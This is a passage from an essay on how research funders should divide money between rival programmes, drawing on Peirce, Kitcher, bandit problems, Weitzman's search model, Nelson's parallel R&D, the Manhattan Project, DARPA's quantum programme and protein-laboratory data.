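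German and Japanese groups had kept working on stellarators. In 1980 the group at Garching ran one without any current in the plasma, and the confinement time rose from 5 to 20 milliseconds. Its density multiplied by confinement time, a standard measure, was at least five times that of tokamaks of similar size, though the plasma was much cooler than in the best large ones. The group's successors run Wendelstein 7-X, the largest stellarator in the world. In May 2025 they sustained a plasma for 43 seconds with a higher product of density, temperature and confinement time than any tokamak had managed for that long. Stellarators don't need the plasma current that Spitzer worried about in 1952, and several companies now want to build stellarator power plants.

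The other alternatives have had mixed fortunes. In 1969 Artsimovich ranked the theta pinch, which squeezes a plasma very quickly, first among the American approaches and Livermore's Astron device second. The Astron project ended in 1973. In 1986 the US government shut down its largest magnetic mirror, an open-ended tube with strong fields at both ends, before anyone had run an experiment on it, but a group in Wisconsin started up a new mirror in 2024.

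Tokamaks kept improving. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) lists a 1997 experiment at JET, the European tokamak in England, with ions at 28 keV, more than sixty times the Soviet figure of 1968. By Meade's figures, JET's best fusion output that year was about 65% of the heating power. The first laboratory experiment to get more energy out of the fuel than went into it used lasers, at Livermore in December 2022. Most of its funding came from the nuclear weapons budget.

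## How much money to shift: what each additional unit buys

Under the funding rule, a programme gets "most funds" once the funder is satisfied that its lead is real. In 1879 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a method for calculating how much that should be. He was measuring gravity with pendulums for the United States Coast Survey at the time, and wanted to know how to divide a fixed budget among several investigations. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains that his answer was to fund each line of research up to the point where one more experiment is worth the same in all of them.

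Peirce used "economic urgency" to mean the value of the next piece of research relative to its cost. If one line of research is more urgent than another, moving a dollar from the less urgent line to the more urgent one gains more than it loses, so the funder should keep moving dollars until the urgencies are equal. This usually happens because urgency falls as work goes on. When a physicist averages repeated measurements, for example, the error shrinks with the square root of their number, so the 100th measurement reduces it by only about an eighth as much as the 25th. Peirce's own example was chemistry. William Wollaston had made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, but by the 1870s a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not find anything as interesting.

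The funder should therefore not choose by which programme is better, or even by which has achieved more per dollar so far. A programme can be far ahead and still have little use for more money, because its best people already have what they need. Hardly anyone noticed Peirce's note for a century, but Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks it could be called the first piece of modern scientific research in all of economics.

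### When each extra worker adds less

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher applied the same reasoning to rival approaches. He begins with the chemists of the 1780s, who disagreed about whether burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose that, on the evidence, the phlogiston theory had a probability of 0.51 and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would switch theories that afternoon. Kitcher thinks a community that behaves like this is badly run.

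To find a better division, he imagines N workers and two methods for discovering the structure of a molecule. A return function gives the chance that a method succeeds when n people work on it. In his simpler version, that chance is

p_i(n) = p_i(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p_i is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly adding workers raises the chance towards that limit. If k is 0.05, each new worker closes about 5% of the remaining gap, and the first 14 workers bring the chance halfway to p_i.

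Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the chance that somebody finds the structure is the sum of the two chances:

p1(1 − e^(−kn)) + p2(1 − e^(−k(N−n)))

One more worker adds about k·p1·e^(−kn) to this total on method 1, or k·p2·e^(−k(N−n)) on method 2. Setting these equal, as Peirce would, and taking logarithms gives the best number for method 1:

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

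If the formula gives more than N, everyone should work on method 1. This happens when ln p1 − ln p2 is greater than kN, meaning that the lead is large, the workforce is small or the methods respond slowly.

Suppose there are 100 workers, with p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0.3. If every worker costs the same, the best number of workers for method 1 is also the best percentage of the money to spend on it.

| k | Workers needed to get halfway | Best number on method 1 | Success with best split | Success with 50 on each | Success with all on method 1 |
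|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 139 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 85 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 67 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Method 1 is twice as promising as method 2. With k at 0.05, it should still get only 57 of the 100 workers, because by then it has nearly reached its limit and the other 43 are more useful on method 2. With k at 0.005, neither method gets near its limit, so all 100 should work on method 1.

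The same formula shows how much money new evidence should move. In Kitcher's story about the chemists, the reversal from 0.51 to 0.49 would move less than one worker in a hundred if k is 0.05. A confirmed prediction moves more. The one in the earlier example raised a programme's probability from 0.2 to 0.67. If a rival also started at 0.2 and predicted the result no better than the other alternatives did, its probability falls to about 0.08, which makes the leader eight times as likely to be right. These probabilities can stand in for p1 and p2 if a programme on the right track would succeed given enough workers. The best split then moves from 50 workers on each to 71 on the leader. A second confirmation of the same strength would raise this to 92, and a third would move everyone to the leader. If k is 0.02, the first confirmation is enough to move everyone.

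"Most funds" can mean 71% or 100% after the same discovery, depending on k. Misjudging how promising the programmes are matters less than misjudging k, because the split depends only on the logarithm of the ratio of their promise. If k is 0.05, doubling the leader's advantage moves only seven more workers to it.

Funders rarely know k, but they can limit how much they lose by not knowing it. Putting everyone on the leader can lose at most the rival's whole chance of success. When that chance is 0.3, the possible loss is serious, and in the table an even split is never far from the best. After the confirmed prediction, concentrating can lose at most 0.08, while an even split could lose as much as 0.13. I think this is the model's best argument for the second part of the funding rule, that a funder who is unsure about returns should lean towards dividing when the rivals are close and towards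 concentrating when one is well ahead. The argument assumes that the 0.08 is roughly right, and that the funder decides only once and cannot learn from the results.

Kitcher acknowledges that his assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed matters, though he expects similar conclusions without it. If their chances are independent and a second discovery adds nothing, the best number of people to put on method 1 rises from 57 to about 62, and the overall chance of success falls from 0.83 to 0.68. Dividing people between the methods is still better than putting everyone on method 1, but by much less.

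### Critical mass

Some programmes produce almost nothing until enough people work on them. Half a particle accelerator makes no discoveries. For such cases Kitcher uses an S-shaped return function:

p_i(n) = p_i(3n² − 2n³/kN) / (k²N²) for n below kN, and p_i from there on

He reuses the letter k, now for the fraction of the whole workforce that a method needs to reach its maximum chance of success, so a large k means a slow method. A method with a tenth of the workers it needs has about 3% of that maximum chance. With a quarter it has 16%, and with half it has 50%.

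With the same 100 workers and prospects of 0.6 and 0.3, each method needs 40 people if k is 0.4, and any split that gives both at least 40 achieves the maximum of 0.9. If k is 0.8, there are too few people to staff both fully, and the best split is about 69 to 31. That gives 0.67, compared with 0.60 if everyone works on method 1. Once k reaches 1, it is best for everyone to work on method 1. If k is 1.5, doing so gives 0.44, while an even split gives only 0.23.

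Peirce's principle of equalising the returns from one more worker finds the best division only if those returns are falling, so it can mislead a funder here. Suppose two programmes are equally promising, at 0.45 each, and k is 1.5. With 50 workers on each, one more worker would add the same to either, as Peirce wanted, but the chance of success is 0.23. Putting all 100 on either programme raises it to 0.33. The even split is the worst possible because both programmes are still at the stage where each worker makes the next one more useful.

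This also counts against the first part of the funding rule, which says to diversify while no programme is making empirical progress. If the budget is too small to bring even one programme to its limit, and small efforts achieve little, the funder should back only one, chosen by coin toss if necessary. A small reserve for the rival also achieves little. Suppose each programme needs 120 people to reach its limit and the funder moves 10 of the 100 workers from the leader to the rival. The leader's chance drops from 0.56 to 0.51, and the rival's chance is still below 0.01. But if the leader needs only 80 people, the other 20 add nothing there, so the funder can move them without lowering the leader's chance.

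Fusion researchers probably faced both kinds of return at different times. Princeton learnt a great deal from its cheap conversion of Model C, but a large machine such as the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor produces no plasma until funders have paid for nearly all of it. When the next step is that large, the funder may have to choose between one such machine and none.

Extra workers can even do harm. Kitcher credits Stephen Stich with pointing out that a crowd of observers will disturb sensitive animals. Neither of Kitcher's functions includes this effect.

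### When the choice is between theories

A method either finds the structure or fails, and Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell which. Theories are harder to model, since a false theory can look good for a long time. He therefore gives a separate condition for two rival theories, which have probabilities q1 and q2 of being true. He assumes that exactly one is true, that both currently face problems, and that only a true theory can overcome all its problems.

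If everyone works on theory 1, the community gains u1 if the theory is true (probability q1) and loses u1 if it is false (probability q2). The expected value of concentrating is therefore q1·u1 − q2·u1, or (q1 − q2)·u1.

If the community divides its effort and one theory overcomes its problems while the other does not, it gains a smaller amount, u2. If nothing gets settled, it gains 0. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems when both have enough workers. The expected value of dividing is q1·p·u2 + q2·p·u2, which is just p·u2 because q1 and q2 add up to 1. Dividing is better if

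p·u2 > (q1 − q2)·u1

Suppose p is 0.5, u2 is 0.6 and u1 is 1. Dividing is then worth 0.3 regardless of the evidence. If q1 is 0.6, concentrating is worth only 0.2, so the community should divide. If q1 is 0.8, concentrating is worth 0.6, so it becomes the better choice once q1 passes 0.65. Growing evidence for one theory can therefore justify a sudden move from dividing to concentrating, which is closer to the funding rule than the gradual shift in the model of methods is.

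But Kitcher sets up the problem with q1 and q2 nearly equal, as in his story about the chemists. The algebra also works at 0.8, but that is a larger gap than he had in mind.

Two of his choices also affect the comparison in opposite directions. He describes work on a false theory as completely wasted, yet he counts it as a loss of u1 rather than as zero. A loss makes sense if the whole community ends up believing something false, but a funder who pursues a theory without accepting it risks less. He also multiplies the value of dividing by p, but assumes that a community working only on the true theory is certain to solve its problems. If we count wasted work as zero and apply p to both strategies, the condition for dividing becomes u2 > q1·u1, and the decision flips at 0.6 instead of 0.65. The two choices happen to nearly cancel out with these numbers.

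The requirement that one of the two theories is true is harder to fix. Both leading programmes in quantum gravity may be wrong, and Kitcher himself suggests that a more realistic model would allow for this.

### Can ambition do the funder's work?

Peirce wrote that his note applied only to research aimed at the truth, and that the economics would be "entirely different" for people who wanted personal distinction. Kitcher worked out some of that economics and found that selfish scientists may divide themselves among research programmes better than high-minded ones. If so, a funder has less need to correct the balance between programmes.

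Suppose whoever finds the structure of the molecule wins a prize, and each user of the successful method is equally likely to win it. A scientist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so crowding can make even the best method unattractive. With 100 scientists, prospects of 0.6 for method 1 and 0.3 for method 2, and k = 0.05 in the simpler return function, people stop switching when 72 of them are on method 1. The chance that someone finds the structure is then 0.81, close to the best possible 0.83 and far above the 0.60 they would get if everyone chose the method more likely to be right.

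This can fail when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose each method needs 40 people and all 100 are on method 1. Anyone who moves alone achieves next to nothing on method 2 and cuts their own chance of the prize by about nine-tenths, so nobody moves. But a group of 14 would gain by moving together. Kitcher concludes that science can benefit when laboratory directors can take their staff with them. A funder could get the same effect by paying for a whole group at once instead of one individual.

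Michael Strevens made a stronger claim in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, and a rival who was a week behind gets none. Strevens argues that this rule, though it looks unfair, directs scientists to where they are most useful to society. Weisberg explains in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) that it draws them to projects that are likely to succeed and to projects with few competitors. Compared with a scheme that rewards scientists for how much they raise their own project's chance of success, Strevens found that the priority rule puts more people on the most promising project and that this is closer to the best allocation. That makes sense if a second discovery of the same thing is worth nothing, since under that assumption the best number on method 1 in the worked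 example rose from 57 to about 62.

Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) that both models give scientists knowledge they don't have, namely the return functions and where everyone else is working. To see how much this matters, they simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with the same maximum chance of success and the same payoff. They scattered the scientists over a 35-by-35 surface, where the distance between two scientists represented how hard it was for them to communicate. Each scientist could see only the colleagues within a certain radius.

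When every scientist could see what all the others were working on, the simulation reproduced Strevens's results. When the radius of vision was 12 or less, most scientists chose the easier project, which was a very poor allocation for a community of that size. Below 7, nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who see only a few colleagues on the easier project overestimate how much it needs them. Muldoon and Weisberg add that the priority rule would make this crowding worse because it already favours the leading project.

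They also let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were. This did much less harm. The true values on their scale were 0.02 and 0.03, and even when individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.02, only 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. In another version, with a larger gap between the projects, almost 12% did. Disagreement might even be useful. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that scientists who estimate the odds differently will spread out across projects without any incentive to do so.

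These results are more encouraging for funders than they look, because the most damaging kind of ignorance was not knowing where others work, and an agency has a list of the people it pays. It is less likely to know what other agencies are doing. *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) found that Danish money went disproportionately to a small elite and a select group of topics, and suggests that lack of coordination between funders is part of the reason.

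The return functions themselves are a bigger difficulty. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that a project has an objective 25% chance of success. The phlogiston chemists were never going to succeed, and the biologists who thought that genes were made of DNA were always right. A probability between 0 and 1 can therefore only express how much someone would bet on a project, and followers of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend doubt that anybody can predict research well enough to bet sensibly. That is a good reason not to treat the estimates as precise. I don't think it makes the calculation useless, because funders already bet on which projects will succeed when they divide a budget.

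The models also leave out other practical considerations. Viola points out that moving scientists from one method to another always requires retraining. He recommends adjusting the balance mainly through training and hiring, so a large shift would take years. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, models scientists who trade off the impact of their work, its chance of success and its speed, and finds that credit-seekers do not form particularly effective communities. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, observe that models like Kitcher's suit races with one finishing line, such as the race for the structure of DNA. In most research, a discovery gives other groups something new to work on. This is usually true of a programme in Lakatos's sense, so "the chance that it succeeds" is a simplification.

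### Evidence on returns to scale

Researchers usually study how quickly returns fall by comparing large grants with small ones. Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie did this in *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) for 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to funding raised to a power b. Doubling a grant then doubles the impact if b is 1, but raises it by only 41% if b is 0.5.

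The paper's estimates of b ranged from 0.22 to 1.14, depending on the field and the measure. For the number of highly cited papers, the estimates were well below 1 in all three fields. For total citations, they were 0.76, 1.14 and 0.73, and none differed significantly from 1. The paper therefore gives good evidence of diminishing returns on some measures, but a doubled grant may well have doubled a researcher's citations. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers.

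That leftover variation is a reason to spread money. If nobody can tell which researcher will write the important paper, funding two gives a better chance of getting it than funding one. Fortin and Currie calculated that the most-cited paper by a researcher with a large grant got 14% fewer citations, on average, than the most-cited paper from a pair of researchers with half as much each. They also found that researchers whose grants grew did not become more productive, which helps with the worry, in such comparisons, that agencies give more money to people who would have done well anyway.

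Other studies mostly agree. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) give their finding in their title, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. The broadest survey is *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2019), by Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen. In a Research Professional News article about their review, they discuss diminishing returns but warn that the results "are not clear-cut" and that many of the studies have conceptual problems.

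There is also some evidence of critical mass. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (2016) reports that earlier work found a threshold of about five to eight people per research group, and no conclusive evidence that larger groups benefit from their size. Fortin and Currie saw hints that impact did not rise with funding below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but they had data on too few researchers to be sure. If these thresholds are typical, most funders could afford to keep several groups above them.

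Many funders have nevertheless moved towards larger grants. In the largest programme of China's National Natural Science Foundation, the average grant rose from 0.18 million yuan in 2001 to 0.72 million in 2020, according to *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* Besides output per dollar, the case for concentration includes expensive facilities that many scientists share and networks in which they build on each other's results, both listed in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025). A comparison of individual grants will miss most of these benefits, because they go to people other than the grant holder.

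This is one reason the studies are weak evidence about whole programmes. Another is that a funder can concentrate on a programme without giving anyone a large grant. It could fund only string theorists, for example, by giving a thousand of them a little each. Fortin and Currie's results might favour that over giving ten string theorists a lot, but they do not show whether the last hundred string theorists add anything, or whether the money would do more if spent on loop quantum gravity. Eastern Arc's *Maximising Investment in Research*, a position paper from a group of English universities, applies evidence about grant size to the choice between research areas when it cites Fortin and Currie to warn the government against investing heavily in a few areas.

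Programmes could have steeper or flatter returns than the people in them. Ten groups that share data may achieve more than ten times as much as one, but they may also duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Fortin and Currie measured neither effect. Madsen and Aagaard did look at topics, but they measured where the money went rather than what it produced. A funder who wants to estimate k for a programme will have to get the estimate from the programme itself, for instance by asking its researchers what they would stop doing with 20% less money and what they would start doing with 20% more.

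## Paying to learn: allocating money over several rounds

Kitcher's funder divides the budget once. Most real funders decide again every year or every few years, after seeing what the last grants produced. A grant to an unproven programme therefore buys both a chance of a discovery and information the funder can use in the next round.

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem. A funder chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and statisticians call the options "arms". A gambler facing several slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, has to decide which one to play next.

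### Two programmes

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes in each round. The funder knows that programme A has a 0.6 chance of producing a confirmed prediction each round. Programme B is new, and the funder thinks its chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. On average B has a chance of 0.5, so a funder with only one round should choose A.

With two rounds, choosing A both times gives 1.20 expected successes. Choosing B first gives 0.5 in the first round. If B succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is the good kind from 0.5 to 0.9, and its chance of succeeding again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If B fails, the funder switches to A, which has a 0.6 chance of success. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the second round gives 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.71 expected successes. The total is 1.21, slightly more than choosing A twice.

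The funder gives up 0.1 in the first round and gains 0.11 in the second. If there are more rounds, the funder can use the same information in those too.

| Rounds | A every time | B first, then the best continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.04 |

A longer horizon favours exploring. A foundation with a permanent endowment should therefore take more chances on unproven programmes than an agency whose budget runs out in two years. A programme manager judged only on this year's results will choose A every time, and over ten years will lose about one success in seven.

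### The Gittins index

A funder can solve a case this small by working backwards from the last round. With more programmes, the number of possible histories soon becomes too large to work through, and for decades mathematicians thought the general problem was hopeless. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats a story in which someone tells an eminent colleague that the problem has been solved, and the colleague replies that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

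The statistician John Gittins solved an important class of bandit problems in the 1970s. He found that the gambler can calculate a number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, without looking at the other arms, and always pull the arm with the highest index. To find the index of an uncertain programme, the funder imagines an alternative with a fixed, known chance of success and works out how high that chance must be for the two to be equally attractive.

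A's index is 0.6. B's index depends on how much the funder values future successes. If a success in the next round is worth 90% as much as one now, B's index is about 0.81, so the funder should try B unless the known alternative succeeds more than 81% of the time, even though B's average chance of success is only 0.5. If a success in the next round is worth half as much as one now, B's index is 0.61, and B is barely worth trying over A.

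If B fails the first time, its index drops to about 0.46 (with the 90% discount) and the funder moves to A. Working on A teaches the funder nothing about B, so B's index stays at 0.46 and the funder never returns to B. B still has a one in ten chance of being the good kind. The best possible policy therefore sometimes leaves the funder with the worse programme permanently, because finding out which is better would cost more, on average, than it is worth.

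Gittins's result holds under strict conditions:

- The funder pays for one arm at a time.
- An arm that nobody is working on doesn't change.
- Results from one arm reveal nothing about the others.
- The funder discounts the future by the same fraction every round.
- The funder can put probabilities on how good each arm might be.

Research programmes don't meet most of these conditions. For example, they can improve or stall over time, which calls for other models. Scully and Terenin acknowledge that the index is optimal only for a limited set of problems, but argue that comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one often works well for others. Their evidence comes from problems such as scheduling computer jobs, so it is only mildly encouraging for research funders.

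### Searching for one winner

In a bandit problem, an arm can yield a reward each time it is pulled. In many research problems, though, the funder develops several options and uses only the best. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved this version, using the example of Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each box costs c to open and contains an unknown prize x. She can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but she keeps only the best prize.

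Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z, which solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counted as zero when the prize is worth less than z. If Pandora already holds a prize worth exactly z, opening the box gains her as much on average as it costs. She should open boxes in descending order of z, and stop when she holds a prize worth more than the z of every closed box.

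Suppose two projects cost 10 each. The safer one has a 50% chance of yielding 100, so 0.5 × (100 − z) = 10 and z is 80. The long shot has a 10% chance of yielding 300, so 0.1 × (300 − z) = 10 and z is 200. The funder should try the long shot first, even though its expected net value is 20, compared with 40 for the safer project.

Following both plans to the end explains this counterintuitive result. A funder who starts with the safer project will go on to the long shot whatever happens, because even a prize of 100 is below 200, so that plan always costs 20. A funder who starts with the long shot can stop if it succeeds, which saves 10 one time in ten. Starting with the safer project is therefore worth 55, and starting with the long shot is worth 56.

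The order therefore matters much less here than the freedom to continue, since the safer project alone is worth only 40. The same is true of Weitzman's example, in which a company can develop two manufacturing processes. Starting with the riskier one is worth 56.3, and starting with the other is worth 55.9. Scully and Terenin note that looking only one step ahead can lose much more in other cases.

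The long shot goes first in Weitzman's example because its prize is three times as large, so the result is not a general argument for long shots. If all the prizes are worth the same amount R, the reservation value is R − c/p, where p is the chance of success, and the funder should start with the project that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. With a prize of 100, the long shot's reservation value falls from 200 to 0. The prize for finding the right theory of quantum gravity would presumably be much the same whichever theory it was, so this argument gives no reason to begin with the least likely.

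### Paying in stages

In Weitzman's model, Pandora pays the whole cost of opening a box before she learns anything about what is inside, but funders can often pay for a cheap first stage and use the result to decide whether to continue. Weitzman admitted that he had left this out, and later analysed it with the economist Kevin Roberts in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981). They studied projects in which the costs come bit by bit, the benefit comes only at the end, and the funder can stop at any point. They found that the early stages can be worth funding even when the whole project would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

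For example, a programme might cost 100 and have a 30% chance of a discovery worth 300. Its expected benefit is 90, so a funder who has to commit to the whole programme at once should reject it. But suppose the first stage costs only 10, and half the time it shows that the idea cannot work. The other half of the time, the chance of success rises to 60%, and the remaining 90 buys an expected benefit of 180. If the funder can stop after the first stage, the programme is worth 0.5 × (180 − 90) − 10, or 35.

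The entire gain comes from the option to stop after the first stage. If the funder pays for the second stage whatever the first one shows, the programme is worth −10 again. Roberts and Weitzman's argument therefore depends on the funder being willing to cancel a programme after people have built careers on it, and on cheap early work being informative. Princeton's conversion of its stellarator was a good first stage because it was both cheap and informative. No such stage exists for a theory of quantum gravity that no affordable collider could test.

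### Several efforts at once

Weitzman also left out the option of running several projects at once. Richard Nelson, an economist who had studied military projects at the RAND Corporation, had made the case for this in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). Engineers' first estimates of a new design's cost and performance are often badly wrong, but they improve quickly once work begins, and the early work usually costs little compared with full development. Nelson argued that funders should therefore start several designs, wait until early work shows which is most promising, and only then pay to finish one.

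How many designs a funder should start depends on how much their values vary and how much the early work costs. Suppose several designs look equally good at the start, and their final values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million. Early work costs $4 million per design and will show which is best. Starting two designs and keeping the better one adds about $11.3 million on average. A third design adds another $5.6 million. A fourth adds only $3.7 million, less than it costs, so the funder should start three. If the early results are only loosely related to the final values, with a correlation of 0.5, these gains halve and the funder should start only two.

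Trying the designs one after another would be cheaper, since the funder could stop at the first good one, but running them in parallel saves time. Nelson's advice therefore suits problems where the time saved is worth the extra money.

It is close to the funding rule, but Nelson's funder concentrates once the early work shows clearly enough how the designs compare. That may happen long before anyone confirms a prediction.

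### The Manhattan Project

The standard example of parallel research is the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering three ways of separating uranium-235 and two kinds of reactor. They could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all five. By the end of the year they had dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, and reduced one of the reactor types to a backup.

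Up to this point, the planners were doing what Nelson later recommended. Then they went much further, and the army began building full-size plants for the remaining methods before anyone knew whether they would work. The two largest uranium plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, cost about half a billion dollars each, out of roughly $1.9 billion for the whole project. The planners feared that Germany would get a bomb first, so they were willing to pay for factories they might not need.

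Sylvain Lenfle, who studies how organisations manage innovation, re-examined the case in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011). He points out that the managers added new approaches along the way and combined old ones. The usual account is only that they ran several and picked the best. In 1944, with both large uranium plants in trouble, they added a third method called thermal diffusion, which a physicist working for the navy had been developing separately. The thermal diffusion plant cost about $16 million. By the spring of 1945, engineers were running the three methods in series, feeding the enriched output of each into the next.

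Bomb design changed even more sharply. The Los Alamos laboratory planned to use a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously far more often than those in earlier samples. In a plutonium gun, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces came together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun in July. In August its director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised it around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The first implosion bomb worked in a test in July 1945.

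A small group under Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion since 1943, when many of their colleagues thought it impractical, and the laboratory had expanded the effort that autumn. Without this head start, there might have been no usable bomb design for the plutonium from reactors and surrounding plants that had cost about $390 million. All of Los Alamos, including work on the gun design, cost $74 million. This is a good example of a small reserve proving useful when the leading approach fails.

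It is still one example, and people study it because it worked. The project had a single well-defined goal and almost unlimited money, and its managers cared more about saving time than saving money. A funder in peacetime could rarely justify building several half-billion-dollar factories in the hope that one would work. Neddermeyer's group is a better precedent for ordinary funders than the plants at Oak Ridge, because it was cheap.

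### DARPA's quantum programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, is using staged and parallel funding together. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in mid-2024, is meant to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer worth more than it costs. Companies are building qubits, the basic units of such a machine, from very different materials, and DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) notes that no single architecture dominates.

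In Stage A, companies spend six months describing their concept, for up to $1 million. In Stage B, they spend a year on a detailed development plan, for up to $15 million. In Stage C, a government team checks whether the machine can be built as designed and will work, and a company can receive up to $300 million. *DARPA’s quantum benchmarking push* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the first Stage A had 16 companies. DARPA chose 11 companies for Stage B in November 2025. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four of the 11 moved to Stage C in October 2026. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot programme. As of 8 October, DARPA lists two companies in Stage A, seven in Stage B and six in Stage C.

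The award sizes follow Nelson's logic closely. Even if every company received the maximum, 16 Stage A awards and 11 Stage B awards would together cost $181 million, less than one full Stage C award.

The six finalists are each working on a different technology: neutral atoms, silicon spins, superconducting circuits, trapped ions, light, and Microsoft's topological qubits. DARPA says it judges each company on its own merits and does not intend to narrow the field to a few winners, so several companies could pass, or none. In Nelson's scheme, by contrast, the funder compares the designs and completes only the best.

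DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, arguing that the companies do not all face the same obstacles. This forecast could be right even if each company will probably fail. If the six finalists' chances were independent, a chance of about 11% each would be enough to bring the probability of at least one success above 50%. If they share an obstacle, such as a lack of valuable problems for the machines to solve, having six helps less.

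DARPA (2026) tells companies it previously rejected that they are eligible again and should describe their recent advances. This partly avoids the problem in the bandit example, where the funder abandons B after one failure and never learns that B was good. It works because these companies can get money elsewhere and keep improving in the meantime, but a programme in fundamental physics may have no other source of money.

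The initiative is too young to show whether this way of spending money works. Nobody will know until the 2030s whether DARPA promoted the right companies or whether one that dropped out would have done better.

### How large laboratories explore

The best evidence on how scientists themselves make this trade-off comes from protein research. Between 2000 and 2015, the NIH spent $1.3 billion on laboratories that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps in designing drugs. The laboratories had to record every experiment. Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* analyses these records, treating each protein as an arm and each experiment as a pull. The records cover 961,260 experiments on 335,553 proteins, and 98% of the experiments failed.

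Zhuo concentrated on the four largest laboratories from 2005 onwards. They used machine learning to predict which experiments would succeed, so Zhuo first rebuilt those predictions using only the data available on each day. The next step was to compare ten possible decision rules by how well they matched the experiments that the laboratories actually chose. The winner at all four was a version of a rule called "upper confidence bound", under which the laboratory gives each possible experiment a score:

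score = expected reward + √(b/n) − d × t

Here n is 1 for the first experiment on a protein, 2 for the second and so on, and t is the time since the last one. Zhuo estimated b and d from the data. The middle term is a bonus for proteins the laboratory has hardly tried, and it shrinks as experiments accumulate. The last term reflects the laboratories' reluctance to return to old projects. When Zhuo estimated the rule on early years and tested it on later ones, it gave the experiments that took place an average probability of 73–87%, compared with less than 1% for those that didn't. The laboratories had no such formula, but their managers described the process as a rule of thumb, so they seem to have arrived at a similar rule by experience.

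Zhuo then simulated what would have happened under other rules. In this table, 100 is the simulated reward under each laboratory's own rule. The table leaves out the New York laboratory because many of its dates are unreliable.

| Rule | California | Illinois | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run the most promising experiment | 125 | 29 | 35 |
| Gittins index (approximate) | 110 | 58 | 63 |
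| Try every protein once, then the most promising | 128 | 57 | 54 |
| Know every true chance of success, run the most promising | 178 | 191 | 228 |

In Illinois and New Jersey, a laboratory that tried every protein once and then stuck to the most promising, with no further exploration, would have lost about two-thirds of its reward. Zhuo writes that this rule consistently underperformed, and it was never the best, but in California it would have earned 28% more than the laboratory's own rule. The California laboratory ran about nine experiments per protein, while the others ran between two and three, so it may have been exploring in the wrong way. Zhuo says four laboratories are too few to explain the difference.

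An earlier draft, *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022), estimated that without exploration the laboratories' output would have fallen by 51% and their citations by 57%. Zhuo has since changed the model, and the newer results are better evidence that the right amount of exploration varies from place to place.

The simulations also show that exploring stops being useful when a laboratory knows every true chance of success. It could then pick the best experiment each day and roughly double its reward. But in Illinois, adding moderately large errors to that knowledge cut the reward from always picking the best by 61%, while the reward from the laboratory's exploring rule fell by only 5%. Research funders' predictions are closer to this error-prone knowledge than to perfect knowledge, given how badly reviewers rank strong proposals.

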